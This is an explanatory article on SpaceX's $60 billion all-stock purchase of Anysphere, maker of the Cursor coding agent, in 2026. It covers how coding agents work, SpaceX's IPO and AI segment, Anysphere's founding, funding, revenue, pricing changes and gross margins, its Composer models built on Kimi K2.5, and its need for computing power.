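# SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of Anysphere, the maker of Cursor

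## What did SpaceX buy, and when?

Anysphere is a San Francisco software company that makes Cursor, an AI tool for writing code. On 16 June 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, agreed to buy Anysphere for $60 billion in SpaceX shares. The purchase closed on 14 August (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*). On 30 November SpaceX renamed Cursor Grok Build, after Grok, the family of language models its AI business develops.

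Four students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded Anysphere in 2022. The company traded under the name of its product, Cursor, and most press reports use that name for both, but SpaceX bought the whole company. SpaceX's *Form 8-K* (2026) announced the signing of the merger agreement and included a copy. Listed American companies must file this form with the Securities and Exchange Commission after a major event. Under the agreement, a SpaceX subsidiary called X67 Inc. would merge into Anysphere, which would continue as a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official, days after its record IPO* (2026). Along with Cursor, SpaceX got Anysphere's own coding models (Composer), its code-review tool Bugbot, and Graphite, a code-review business that Anysphere had agreed to buy in December 2025.

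### What an AI coding agent does

Cursor is an AI coding agent inside a code editor. A coding agent uses a language model to search, write, run and correct code over many steps, whereas a plain chatbot gives an answer that the programmer has to copy into place.

Suppose an online shop's code includes a test, a few lines that check whether a $100 order with a 10% discount comes to $90. The test fails because the code returns $110, so the programmer types "fix the failing test". The agent harness, the software around the model, sends the model this request and a list of tools for searching, opening and changing files and for running commands. A language model can only produce text, so it first writes a request to run the test. The harness runs it and sends back the error message, "expected 90, got 110". The model then requests a search for the word "discount", and the harness returns the file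 that holds the calculation, which adds the discount instead of subtracting it. The model writes a corrected line, and the harness puts it into the file and reruns the test, which passes. The model then writes a short summary and the loop ends.

The editor is the window where the programmer reads and types code. In this example, it shows the new line beside the old one, and the programmer accepts or rejects the change.

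A company can replace the model, the harness or the editor without changing the other two. An agent can also work without an editor. In May 2026 SpaceX's AI business launched its own coding agent, which ran in the terminal, a window for typed commands. This was the first product named Grok Build. xAI's *Introducing Grok Build* describes a "plan mode" for complex tasks, in which the agent lays out its steps and the user can approve the plan, comment on single steps or rewrite it before any code changes. News reports often confuse the parts of a coding product. Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Unveils First Coding Agent in Bid to Rival Anthropic* (2026) called Grok Build both an agent and a model, though the model it ran on was Grok.

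In November, SpaceX switched its own terminal tool to Cursor's harness but kept the tool's interface, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). The tool also gained models from Anthropic and Google, two of SpaceX's rivals in AI, and several open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, credited the harness with making Cursor popular. If that is right, the harness was a large part of what SpaceX bought, since the company already had a model and a terminal tool.

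Until 30 November, the name Grok Build meant only the terminal tool. Since then it has also covered the former Cursor desktop app, as Faisal (2026) explained in *Cursor Is Now Grok Build*.

### Why a rocket company owns an AI laboratory

Musk founded SpaceX in 2002 and the AI company xAI in 2023. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, xAI's purchase of X, the social network formerly called Twitter, took effect on 28 March 2025. SpaceX's purchase of xAI took effect on 2 February 2026 and included Grok, xAI's data centres and X. Fortune (2026) reported at the time that the companies did not disclose the terms. Because Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller in each merger, SpaceX recast its past accounts as if the businesses had always been together. Its figures for 2025 therefore include an AI business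 that it did not yet own.

SpaceX gives electricity as its reason for merging with xAI. AI data centres need a great deal of it, and American power generation grew by only 0.1% a year between 2008 and 2023, according to the prospectus. SpaceX argues that solar panels can produce more than five times as much energy per unit of area in orbit as on the ground, because the sunlight is continuous and the atmosphere doesn't block any of it. SpaceX's rockets would launch satellites carrying AI processors, and Starlink, its satellite internet network, would connect them to users on Earth.

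SpaceX expects to launch the first such satellites in 2028 at the earliest. In 2026 its AI business ran on data centres on the ground in and around Memphis, Tennessee. The first is Colossus, and Colossus II is a group of data centres in Memphis and in Southaven, across the state line in Mississippi. In January 2026 Mississippi officials announced that xAI would spend $20 billion on a data centre near the border, which Fortune counted as the company's third in the area.

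SpaceX reports its results in three segments. The table gives the prospectus figures, in billions of dollars, for revenue, operating profit or loss, and capital spending (money spent on long-lived assets such as rockets, satellites and data centres).

| Segment | Main businesses | Revenue, 2025 | Operating result, 2025 | Revenue, Jan–Mar 2026 | Operating result, Jan–Mar 2026 | Capital spending, Jan–Mar 2026 |
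|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Falcon and Starship rockets, Dragon spacecraft | 4.09 | −0.66 | 0.62 | −0.66 | 1.05 |
| Connectivity | Starlink | 11.39 | +4.42 | 3.26 | +1.19 | 1.33 |
| AI | Data centres, Grok, X | 3.20 | −6.36 | 0.82 | −2.47 | 7.72 |

Anysphere joined SpaceX's AI segment, which had the largest losses of any segment. In the first quarter of 2026, the AI segment brought in about 17% of SpaceX's revenue and accounted for about 76% of its capital spending. Only Starlink made a profit.

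In the third quarter of 2026, revenue from SpaceX's AI segment nearly tripled to $7.6 billion, passing Starlink's, and SpaceX made its first operating profit as a listed company. In *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, Gerut (2026) named the purchase of Cursor among the causes, along with Grok, leases of computing capacity and reported deals with Anthropic and Google.

Cursor's part in that jump was probably small. When the deal was signed, The Next Web put Anysphere's annualised business revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at about $2.6 billion, based on figures the company had given Reuters. SpaceX owned Anysphere for about seven weeks of the third quarter. Seven weeks of revenue at the annualised rate would be some $350 million, less than 5% of the segment's $7.6 billion, and even twice that would be less than 10%. By contrast, The Next Web valued the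 leases to Anthropic and Google at roughly $26 billion a year, or $6.5 billion a quarter, once they run in full.

SpaceX's AI unit has had three names in 2026, which makes the news coverage hard to follow. It was xAI until 6 July, when it became SpaceXAI (Gizmodo, 2026). On 4 October Musk said he would rename it SpaceXSI. President Donald Trump had been urging people to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Reuters, *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*, 2026). Musk set no date for the switch, but the unit was using the new name by the end of November, when it announced the renaming of Cursor.

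### The stock-market listing

SpaceX's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 12 June 2026, and the company signed the Anysphere agreement four days later. It had priced its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public, at $135 a share on 11 June.

Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Raises $75 Billion in Biggest Debut of All Time* (2026) reported that SpaceX raised $75 billion by selling 555.6 million shares, more than double the previous record, the oil company Saudi Aramco's $29.4 billion listing in 2019. Four days later, SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) gave a higher figure of about $85.7 billion.

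The difference is the over-allotment, or greenshoe. The banks that ran the sale could buy up to 83,333,333 more shares from SpaceX at the offer price within 30 days. Banks in this position usually sell more shares than the company has issued. If the price then falls, they buy the extra shares back in the market, which supports the price. If it rises, they buy the extra shares from the company. SpaceX's price rose, and the banks bought all 83,333,333 shares, bringing the total to 638,888,888.

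That many shares at $135 come to $86.25 billion, about half a billion dollars more than SpaceX announced. SpaceX did not explain the gap. Bank fees might account for it, although SpaceX described its figure as gross proceeds, which normally means the sum before fees.

SpaceX used none of this money to pay for Anysphere. It bought the company in an all-stock deal, paying with its own shares instead of cash, so Anysphere's shareholders became shareholders in SpaceX. SpaceX's market value was more than $2.5 trillion at the close of trading on 15 June, according to Daily Sabah's *Fresh off IPO, SpaceX to buy AI coding platform Cursor for $60B* (2026), and the $60 billion price was about 2.4% of that.

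The new shareholders gained little say in the company. They received Class A shares, which carry one vote each, while Musk also holds Class B shares, which carry ten. According to the prospectus, he would hold about 82% of the voting power after the IPO, enough to decide almost any shareholder vote alone.

### Timeline, April to December 2026

The sale grew out of a partnership. In April, SpaceX and Anysphere agreed to develop coding tools together, and SpaceX obtained an option to buy Anysphere (Crowdfund Insider, *SpaceX Completes Acquisition of Cursor, Advancing AI Compute Strategy*, 2026).

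- 21 April: SpaceX announces that it may buy Anysphere for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for their joint work.
- 14 May: xAI launches the first Grok Build, a coding agent for the terminal.
- 11 June: SpaceX prices its IPO at $135 a share.
- 12 June: SpaceX shares begin trading on Nasdaq.
- 15 June: The IPO closes, with the over-allotment included.
- 16 June: SpaceX signs the agreement to buy Anysphere.
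- 6 July: xAI becomes SpaceXAI.
- 8 July: SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.5, a model that it trained alongside Cursor, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.
- 14 August: The purchase of Anysphere closes.
- August: OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says that it will cut off Cursor's access to its models on 12 November.
- 4 October: Musk says that SpaceXAI will become SpaceXSI.
- 20 October: SpaceX reports that quarterly AI revenue has passed Starlink's.
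- 12 November: OpenAI's original deadline passes with its models still available in Cursor and, according to AlternativeTo, no new end date.
- 30 November: SpaceX renames Cursor as Grok Build.
- 7 December: Deadline for users who call the agent from other apps to switch from the tag @Cursor to @Build.

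## How did Anysphere grow from a student startup to a $60 billion company?

Anysphere spent most of 2022 on other products before it built Cursor. It released the editor in early 2023, and by May 2026 its annualised revenue had reached $3 billion. Investors valued the company at $400 million in mid-2024 and at $29.3 billion in November 2025. SpaceX agreed to pay about twice as much seven months later.

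### The founders and their first projects

Michael Truell, Sualeh Asif, Aman Sanger and Arvid Lunnemark met as students at MIT. Truell, who became chief executive, started programming at 11 to make his own mobile games, according to *Cursor's 25-year-old CEO is a former Google intern* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). At 18, while an intern at Google, he took a coding test for Neo Scholars, a programme for young technologists that admits 30 people a year. Ali Partovi, who ran the programme, was so impressed that he decided to back any project Truell worked on, and became one of Anysphere's first investors.

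In an October 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Cursor Team*, the founders traced their interest in AI to OpenAI's 2020 work on scaling laws, which showed that language models improve predictably as developers add data and computing power. A year later the founders, then students, tried an early version of GitHub Copilot, a Microsoft tool that suggests the next few lines as a programmer types, and became convinced that they could do useful work in AI without first getting a doctorate.

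The founders admired Copilot but did not want to compete with it. Their first project was what Truell called a "copilot for mechanical engineers", an AI assistant for the software engineers use to design machine parts. Truell said they chose this field partly because it was sleepy and had little competition. Two of the founders were also working on encrypted messaging. Y Combinator, a startup investor, called the engineering project promising in the episode note for its 2025 interview with Truell, but Truell said the first ideas had failed and the team was desperate.

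Alameda Research, an early backer tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, paid $200,000 for about 5% of Anysphere in April 2022, according to *SpaceX just offered $60 billion for Cursor* (2026), from the newsletter The AI Corner. That price implies the whole company was worth about $4 million. FTX went bankrupt later that year, and its estate sold the stake for the same $200,000. At SpaceX's purchase price, 5% of Anysphere would be worth $3 billion, though the shares issued in later funding rounds would have shrunk Alameda's portion.

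The founders turned to programming tools after about six months on the engineering project. They began with narrow ones, such as a helper for financial analysts who write code. At the end of 2022, they got early access to GPT-4, which OpenAI released the following March. It was so much better than earlier models that they expected all programming to eventually be done through such systems, and they decided to build a complete programming environment.

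The first prototype took about two weeks, Truell recalled in a speech reported by Lake (2026) in *Cursor’s 25-year-old CEO turned a Discord server into a talent pipeline*. The first two users disliked it, but a few programmers kept using it every day, and the founders constantly changed the product to suit these users and themselves. Many of the users gathered on Discord, a chat service, where they reported faults and swapped advice. Anysphere hired some of its employees from that group.

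### Why the founders copied Microsoft's editor

Cursor is a modified copy, or fork, of Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's popular code editor. Microsoft publishes the source code of VS Code and lets anyone copy and change it. Anysphere could more easily have written a plug-in, an add-on that runs inside VS Code, like Copilot.

A plug-in can change only the parts of an editor that the editor's maker allows. Truell expected AI to change programming so much that these limits would soon get in the way. With a fork of VS Code, Anysphere could redesign any part of the window, decide what each key did and show the model's proposed changes however it liked. It also didn't have to write an editor from scratch, and programmers who knew VS Code had little new to learn.

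The fork also let the same people work on the interface and the models. Asif said that the person designing the interface sat about 18 feet from the person training the model, and that they were often the same person. If a new model could predict a change further down the file, for example, the team could immediately build a way to display it.

But programmers had to switch editors, which many are reluctant to do. The founders had reason to think good AI would overcome this reluctance, because they had switched editors for it themselves. All four had used Vim, an older editor controlled almost entirely from the keyboard. Sanger moved to VS Code in 2021 because it was the only editor that offered Copilot.

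Microsoft owned both VS Code and Copilot, so Anysphere was competing with the company whose editor it had copied. Sanger argued that a startup could still win by moving faster than Microsoft. Every improvement in the models makes new features possible, so a product even a few months ahead is much more useful. Copilot's slow development in those years supports his argument. But the same reasoning favours the companies that make the models, since they know first what a new model can do. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models Cursor offered, later became its most dangerous competitors.

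### From completing code to managing agents

Cursor's best-known early feature was Tab, which predicts the programmer's next edit. Ordinary code completion continues the line the programmer is typing. Tab can also propose changes to existing lines and move to the next place that needs one. Suppose a programmer adds a currency setting to a function that calculates prices. Every line that uses the function now needs the same setting. Tab suggests the first change. When the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it, Tab jumps to the next, perhaps 18 lines down. The programmer still decides what to change but types much less.

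The suggestions have to appear almost instantly, or the programmer will have typed the change already. Sanger described several ways in which Anysphere made them fast:

- It trained small models for this one task. They read a great deal of surrounding code but write only a little.
- The models have a sparse design, in which only part of the network works on each piece of text.
- The system stores its calculations for code it has already read, so it doesn't have to start again at every keystroke.
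- It uses a form of speculative decoding. The system guesses several words ahead by a cheap method, and the model checks all of them at once.

With chat, programmers could describe a change in ordinary English. The model wrote the code, and the editor marked the old lines in red and the new ones in green. This saved more typing than Tab did and helped people who knew what they wanted but not how to write it. In the early versions, the programmer still had to guide the work closely, one request at a time.

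Agents took over more of those steps, as in the earlier discount example, so the programmer only had to set a task and check the result. In December 2025, Truell told a conference that programmers could increasingly step back from the code and hand over whole tasks (Fortune, 2025). He distinguished this from "vibe coding", in which people build software without looking closely at the code.

During 2025 Anysphere also made its agents available in web browsers, on phones and in the terminal. Programmers could give an agent a task without opening the editor, so controlling the editor became less of an advantage for Anysphere.

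Cursor 2.0, released on 29 October 2025, let a programmer run up to eight agents at once on a single request. According to Cursor's *New Coding Model and Agent Interface*, each agent works in its own copy of the project, on the same computer or a remote one, so the agents can't overwrite each other's files. The new main window listed agents instead of files, a redesign that a plug-in could hardly have made.

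A programmer could give the same hard problem to several models and keep the best answer. Anysphere said this improved results significantly, but its launch announcement on Cursor's website included no measurements. The company also acknowledged that faster coding had shifted the delays to reviewing and testing code. It added quicker ways to inspect an agent's changes and a built-in browser where an agent could test the web pages it had made. The release also included Composer, Anysphere's first coding model for agents.

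Cursor 3 followed in April 2026 and gave agents an even larger role. A month earlier, Garfinkle (2026) had warned in *Cursor’s crossroads* that competition from Anthropic and OpenAI could suddenly halt Anysphere's rise. Quiroz-Gutierrez described Cursor 3 as an attempt to compete with Claude Code, the coding agent that Anthropic had launched in February 2025. By June, Truell was aiming for an agent that could work on a project for days and return it finished and tested.

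### The companies Anysphere bought

Anysphere bought several small companies as its product changed. In November 2024 it acquired Supermaven, a code-completion startup founded by Jacob Jackson, for an undisclosed sum. Supermaven's team joined Anysphere to work on Cursor, and Supermaven's separate product shut down a year later.

In July 2025 Anysphere bought Koala, which made software for managing customer relationships. Anysphere wanted Koala's engineers and had no use for the software, which shut down. Several of the engineers formed a team to prepare Cursor for large corporate customers. Around the same time Anysphere hired Travis McPeak, the chief executive of the security startup Resourcely, to lead its security work. Large companies usually examine a supplier's security before they let its software read their code.

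In December 2025, Anysphere agreed to buy Graphite, whose tools help teams check and approve code changes before adding them to a shared project. The purchase addressed the delay in reviewing code. Anysphere already had Bugbot, launched that July, which looks for errors in proposed changes. Anysphere paid for Graphite with cash and its own shares, reportedly at well above the $290 million at which investors had last valued the startup.

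### Funding rounds

Anysphere raised almost all of its money in the last two years before the sale.

| Date | Round | Sum raised | Lead investor | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Seed | $8 million | OpenAI Startup Fund | Undisclosed |
| Mid-2024 | Series A | $60 million | Andreessen Horowitz | $400 million |
| Around December 2024 | Series B | $105 million | Thrive Capital | About $2.5 billion |
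| June 2025 | Series C | $900 million | Thrive Capital | $9.9 billion |
| November 2025 | Series D | $2.3 billion | Accel and Coatue | $29.3 billion |

The rounds add up to about $3.37 billion, close to the $3.38 billion total in eWeek's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX to Acquire AI Startup Cursor for $60B*.

In November 2025 investors paid $2.3 billion for new shares in Anysphere, about 8% of the company. The price of those shares implied a valuation of $29.3 billion, including the $2.3 billion. A valuation based on the sale of a small stake is weaker evidence of a company's value than an offer for the whole company.

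Investors competed hard for stakes in Anysphere. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz usually reserves its AI chips for companies it has funded, but it offered Anysphere's founders access before investing. It then agreed to invest in the Series A after only two meetings, The Information reported. In November 2024, about four months after that round, several firms were bidding around six times the price.

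Some of the investors were also suppliers or competitors. OpenAI's fund led the first round, and OpenAI later wanted to buy the company, but Anysphere turned it down, according to the research firm Sacra. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, Google back $2.3B round for AI code editor startup Cursor* (2025) reported that Google and the chipmaker Nvidia joined the last round. Google supplied models to Cursor and sold its own coding tools. Bloomberg's *AI Startup Cursor Raises Funds at $29.3 Billion Valuation* (2025) reported that the company's value had roughly tripled within months. Anysphere was discussing another round, at about $50 billion, when SpaceX obtained its option.

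One founder had left by the time of the Series D. Lunnemark departed in October 2025 to start an AI research company, Integrous Research.

### Revenue

After a free trial, Cursor cost $20 a month for individuals or $40 per user for businesses, with separate contracts for large companies. *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, Asplund's analysis for Sacra, reports that annualised revenue went from $1 million to $100 million in about a year. Cursor reached $100 million about two years after its release. Quiroz-Gutierrez compared its growth with that of the workplace chat service Slack, which took two and a half years to reach $100 million, and the file-storage company Dropbox, which took four.

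| Date | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | $65 million |
| January 2025 | $100 million |
| April 2025 | $200 million |
| June 2025 | $500 million |
| November 2025 | Over $1 billion |
| End of 2025 | $1.2 billion (Sacra's figure) |
| February 2026 | Over $2 billion |
| May 2026 | $3 billion (reported by Bloomberg) |

The table shows annualized rates, and a company growing this fast takes in much less over a year than its latest annualized rate. Estimating revenue by drawing straight lines between the points in the table gives roughly $550 million for 2025, less than half the annualized rate at the end of that year.

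Anysphere's percentage growth slowed as the company got bigger. Its annualized revenue rose fivefold between January and June 2025, but only by about half between February and May 2026. The later increase was still larger in dollars, at about $1 billion compared with $400 million.

Anysphere's customer base also shifted towards businesses. Cursor (2025) said in its November 2025 funding announcement that revenue from large companies had grown a hundredfold since January. Total annualised revenue had only just passed $1 billion, so large companies can't have accounted for much more than $10 million of the $100 million in annualised revenue in January. Individual programmers and small teams must have paid most of the rest. By June 2026, business customers accounted for most of Anysphere's revenue.

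The change from code completion to agents made a flat monthly price harder to keep, because one agent request can use far more computing power than another. In July 2025 Anysphere replaced the 500 monthly requests in its $20 plan with a limit based on usage. Some customers ran up unexpected charges, and the company apologised and gave refunds.

### Why the revenue figures of June 2026 differ

News reports of the sale put Anysphere's annualised revenue anywhere from $1 billion to $4 billion. Much of the confusion comes from the $2.6 billion figure that the company gave Reuters. On 9 June, Tabahriti's *AI coding startup Cursor, courted by SpaceX, picks London as European hub* described it as business-to-business revenue, which leaves out individual subscribers. Eight days later, IDC's *SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026) put the company's annualised revenue at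 nearly the same number, without limiting it to business customers.

The $2.6 billion is consistent with Bloomberg's total of $3 billion in May. If both figures are right and the rate changed little between them, individual subscribers brought in about $400 million a year, or 13% of the total.

Asplund's $4 billion is an outside estimate and looks high for June. It would mean that revenue had grown by a third in about a month, although it had recently taken three months to grow by half. At the earlier pace, Anysphere would have reached $4 billion in late July. The lowest figure is out of date, because eWeek was repeating in June what Anysphere had announced the previous November, that annualised revenue had passed $1 billion. The best estimate for the time of the agreement is therefore a little over $3 billion.

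### Anysphere at the time of the sale

Cursor had 50,000 business customers and more than a million daily users in December 2025, according to Contrary Research. By June 2026, 67% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, used it, Lake reported. That figure doesn't measure how many of their programmers used it or how often. Cursor was producing about 150 million lines of code a day for corporate customers. Programmers discard or rewrite some of what an agent produces, so the line count is a better measure of activity than of usefulness.

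Anysphere's customers included Salesforce, Samsung, British Airways, BP, Nokia and the drugmaker Sanofi. In June the company announced a European headquarters in London and plans for smaller offices in Paris, Munich, Frankfurt, Amsterdam and Stockholm. It had 70 to 80 employees in Europe, the Middle East and Africa and wanted about 200 by the end of the year. Ismail Elmas, who ran the business there, told Reuters that more customers, especially in regulated industries, were asking to keep their data in the region.

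Anysphere had just over 300 employees, up from about 150 in August 2025. Its annualised revenue was $3 billion, or nearly $10 million per employee, but it had to spend much of that money on the AI models behind Cursor.

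## Why did Cursor need a partner with its own computing power?

Anysphere bought most of the models behind Cursor from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which all sold their own coding tools. The more its customers used Cursor, the more Anysphere paid its competitors. It started training its own models to end this dependence, but in April 2026 it said a shortage of computing power was holding them back.

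### Suppliers that were also competitors

Anthropic was Anysphere's most important supplier, and for a time the two companies depended on each other almost equally. Cursor once brought in 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue, according to an unnamed employee quoted in *The Quiet, Galactic Ambitions of Cursor CEO Michael Truell* (Goel and Rollet, 2026). Before Anthropic launched Claude Code, its executives privately assured Anysphere's leaders that the tool was mostly a research effort. By February 2026, Claude Code had annualised revenue of $2.5 billion, about $500 million more than Cursor.

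Anysphere's executives also worried about losing access to Anthropic's models altogether. Anthropic had cut off Windsurf, another AI coding startup, while Windsurf was discussing a sale to OpenAI.

Even a reliable supplier could limit Anysphere's profits. IDC pointed out that Anysphere had to pay the same expensive suppliers more as people used Cursor more, so revenue could grow quickly without margins improving much. The suppliers also decided when better models came out.

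A company that owns an AI model can charge less for its use than a company that pays for access to it. If Anthropic charges other companies $1 for a task that costs it 50 cents to run, Anysphere has to charge more than $1 to make a profit. Anthropic can sell the same task through Claude Code for 80 cents and still make 30 cents. Anysphere paid open-market rates, according to Futurum's *Why SpaceX-Cursor Works for Both*. One venture investor believed that Anthropic was deliberately using price to crowd Cursor out.

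*Cursor Goes To War For AI Coding Dominance* (2026) recounts that Anysphere's employees returned from the holidays on 5 January 2026 to a meeting with a slide deck titled "War Time". Some of them had spent the break trying Anthropic's new model, Opus 4.5. They found that programmers no longer had to check every line it wrote, and so had less need for an editor designed for reading code. Truell told the staff that the company needed its own model. He cancelled unnecessary meetings and warned people that they might change teams that week. Anysphere had released its first Composer model in October, so the meeting raised the priority of existing work.

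Some customers and employees left over the next two months. One investor told Fortune (2026) that several startups in his portfolio were moving off Cursor. Anysphere's head of engineering left, and two other engineers went to SpaceX and xAI in March. But Anysphere's annualised revenue rose from $2 billion to $3 billion between February and May, so it must have gained far more business than it lost.

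### A $20 subscription and a heavy user

Anysphere charged individual subscribers a flat fee but paid its suppliers by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. Until June 2025, the $20 plan included 500 requests a month, or 250 if they all went to Anthropic's Sonnet models, because each of those counted as two.

Anysphere roughly broke even on most subscribers. It estimated that $20 paid for about 225 requests to Sonnet 4, or 9 cents each, a figure customers quoted in complaints on the Cursor forum. At that rate, all 250 requests would cost about $22, and many subscribers used fewer.

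The average cost of an agent request was misleading because costs varied so much. Anysphere reported that the hardest requests cost about ten times as much as simple ones. If a heavy user spent all 250 requests on long tasks at 60 cents each, the model fees would come to $150, while the subscription would bring in $20.

Suppose nine other subscribers cost Anysphere $10 each. The ten together pay $200 and cost $240, so the company loses $40 even though it makes money on nine of them. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the service, is minus 20%. A flat fee also tends to attract the heaviest users, because they get the most for their money.

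On 16 June 2025 Anysphere changed the plan "from request limits to compute limits", in the words of Cursor's *Clarifying June 16 Pro Changes*. The $20 now bought at least $20 of model use at the suppliers' list prices. The plan also included unlimited use of Tab, and Anysphere introduced unlimited use of Auto, a setting in which Cursor chooses the model. The heavy user in the example would use up the allowance after 33 requests and pay $130 more for the other 217.

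Many customers learned of the change from their bills. They were used to a plan that slowed down or stopped at the limit, and some had understood "unlimited" to cover every model. One wrote that he had carelessly given the agent huge amounts of text and told it to "try harder" because he thought it cost him nothing. In early July Anysphere apologised and promised full refunds of unexpected charges made between 16 June and 4 July.

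The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Cursor*, guessed that Anysphere had been losing money on customers who packed a lot of work into each request. He saw the change as a sign that investors would soon stop paying for users' tokens.

The new terms reduced the losses but brought in little profit. Anysphere sold the extra usage at cost, so it made no money there. It also offered a $200 plan with 20 times the usage of the $20 plan. If that meant 20 times the guaranteed allowance, a customer could get $400 worth of model usage for $200. Anthropic had an almost identical $200 plan for Claude Code, and Willison expected that few programmers would pay for both.

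Charging by usage also made it easier to compare Cursor with its suppliers. One customer asked on the forum why anyone should buy $20 of model use through Cursor when they could buy it directly from the model's maker.

### What is known about gross margins

Software companies usually have gross margins of 70% to 80%. Anysphere's gross margin was negative in August 2025, according to sources who spoke to Dotan (2025) for *Cursor's Popularity Has Come at a Cost*. The margin varied from week to week, and the biggest losses came from a small group of individual programmers. Large corporate customers were much more profitable for Anysphere because they paid partly per employee and partly by usage.

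The most quoted figure is from Asplund, who put Cursor's gross margin at about minus 20% in June 2026. He published no method, so readers cannot tell whether he based it on accounts, interviews or a model of Cursor's costs. It also conflicts with Sacra's own profile of the company, which describes a slight gross profit by April 2026. The Next Web (2026) reported the same improvement that month and credited Composer and cheaper outside models. Both reports are consistent with Cursor still losing money on individuals but offsetting those losses with large customers, which by then provided about 60% of revenue.

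A margin of minus 20% is more believable for the summer of 2025. Annualised revenue was then at least $500 million, or about $42 million a month, so Anysphere would have lost about $8 million a month before salaries at that margin. Dotan reported that the company was using up a "single digit" amount of cash each month, presumably in millions of dollars. The two figures are just about compatible, although advance payments from large customers could have hidden a bigger loss. By June 2026, at $3 billion of annualised revenue, the same margin would have meant losing $600 million a year.

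SpaceX's segment results can't settle the question, because they combine Anysphere with Grok, X and the data centres. American rules generally require a buyer to publish an acquired company's accounts only if the purchase exceeds 20% on one of several measures of size. Anysphere's price was about 2.4% of SpaceX's market value, so SpaceX probably didn't have to publish Anysphere's accounts. The best available evidence is the two reports of a small gross profit in April 2026.

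### Composer, Anysphere's own models

With its own model, Anysphere would still pay for the computers that ran it but would no longer pay a competitor's profit on every request. Anysphere built Composer 1 by taking someone else's open-weight model and training it further for coding, according to kwokchain's *Cursor and SpaceX* (2026).

Anysphere increased reinforcement learning more than twentyfold for Composer 1.5. In this training, a model attempts many tasks and gets a score for each result, and the training program adjusts the model to make successful behaviour more likely. A coding model might score highly when its changes pass a project's tests.

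Anysphere trained Composer 2, released in March 2026, in two phases. The first was continued pretraining, in which the model was trained to predict the next piece of text in a collection that was mostly code. The second was reinforcement learning on long coding tasks, some of which took hundreds of actions. Anysphere's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists planning over many steps as one of the aims. As Rush explained in *A technical report on Composer 2*, the company found that the first phase made the second more effective: a model that predicted code better to begin with also became a better agent.

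Anysphere had an advantage in the second phase. It trained Composer in a close imitation of Cursor, with the tools the model would later use for customers. Composer only had to work well in that one harness, while a general-purpose model has to work in many. IDC added that Anysphere could concentrate on coding without worrying whether the model became worse at other tasks, such as writing essays.

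Cursor released Composer 2.5, built with the same method, in May 2026. The table gives the scores Cursor's product page reported for Composer 2.5, its predecessor and two competing models from that spring. Terminal-Bench tests how well models complete tasks in a terminal, and SWE-Bench Multilingual tests how well they fix problems in real software projects in several programming languages.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-Bench Multilingual |
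|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 61.7% | 73.7% |
| Composer 2.5 | 69.3% | 79.8% |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.7 | 69.4% | 80.5% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 82.7% | 77.8% |

Composer 2.5 almost matched Opus 4.7 on both tests but was far behind GPT-5.5 on terminal tasks. On Anysphere's own test, CursorBench, it scored 63.2%, compared with 64.8% for Opus 4.7 and 64.3% for GPT-5.5 at their higher settings. A company's test of its own product deserves some suspicion, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that an outside testing firm, Artificial Analysis, ranked Composer 2.5 third among coding agents and second for cost per task.

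Anysphere charged $0.50 per million tokens that Composer 2.5 read and $2.50 per million that it wrote. A task that involved reading two million tokens of code and writing 40,000 would cost the customer $1.10. A faster version of the model cost six times as much, or $6.60 for the same task.

### The Kimi disclosure

When Anysphere launched Composer 2, it did not mention that the model was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Within days, a user found an internal model name in Cursor that began with "kimi-k2p5", and the discovery spread on X. Moonshot responded with a congratulatory statement, which Willison (2026) copied to his blog. The statement confirmed that Kimi was the foundation and that Anysphere used Kimi through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an authorised commercial agreement.

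Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Anysphere, then said that only about a quarter of the computing power used to make the finished model had gone into Kimi, and the rest into Anysphere's own training. Sanger called it "a miss" not to have named Kimi from the start.

Robinson's figure means that Anysphere used about three times as much computing power on Composer 2 as Moonshot had used on Kimi. That doesn't mean three quarters of the model's ability came from Anysphere, because a language model's basic skills, including its grasp of ordinary English and of programming languages, come from the original pretraining. Anysphere could not have done its part without those skills.

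Anysphere said its own share of Composer 2.5 was more than 85%. If that was also a share of computing power, and the base was the same size, Anysphere used at least 5.7 times as much as Moonshot had. That would be almost double what it used for Composer 2 only two months earlier.

Kimi made Anysphere less dependent on Anthropic and OpenAI, but the company still relied on other laboratories to publish good models. Moonshot could stop releasing its weights, and some large customers might object to a Chinese base model. kwokchain reported that by April Anysphere had begun to pretrain a model from scratch, which would end this reliance but cost much more.

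### The shortage of computing power

Anysphere explained its partnership with SpaceX in an announcement on 21 April 2026. The company wrote that it had wanted to push its training much further but had been "bottlenecked by compute". It said that each increase in computing power had so far produced a noticeably better model, and that SpaceX's Colossus would allow a much larger increase.

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so a company can't assemble the same capacity from spare machines in different places. IDC argued that ordinary cloud providers could not guarantee such large blocks of chips for long enough. Cursor could not quickly build its own data centre either, because such a site needs hundreds of megawatts of electricity and agreements with power companies take years.

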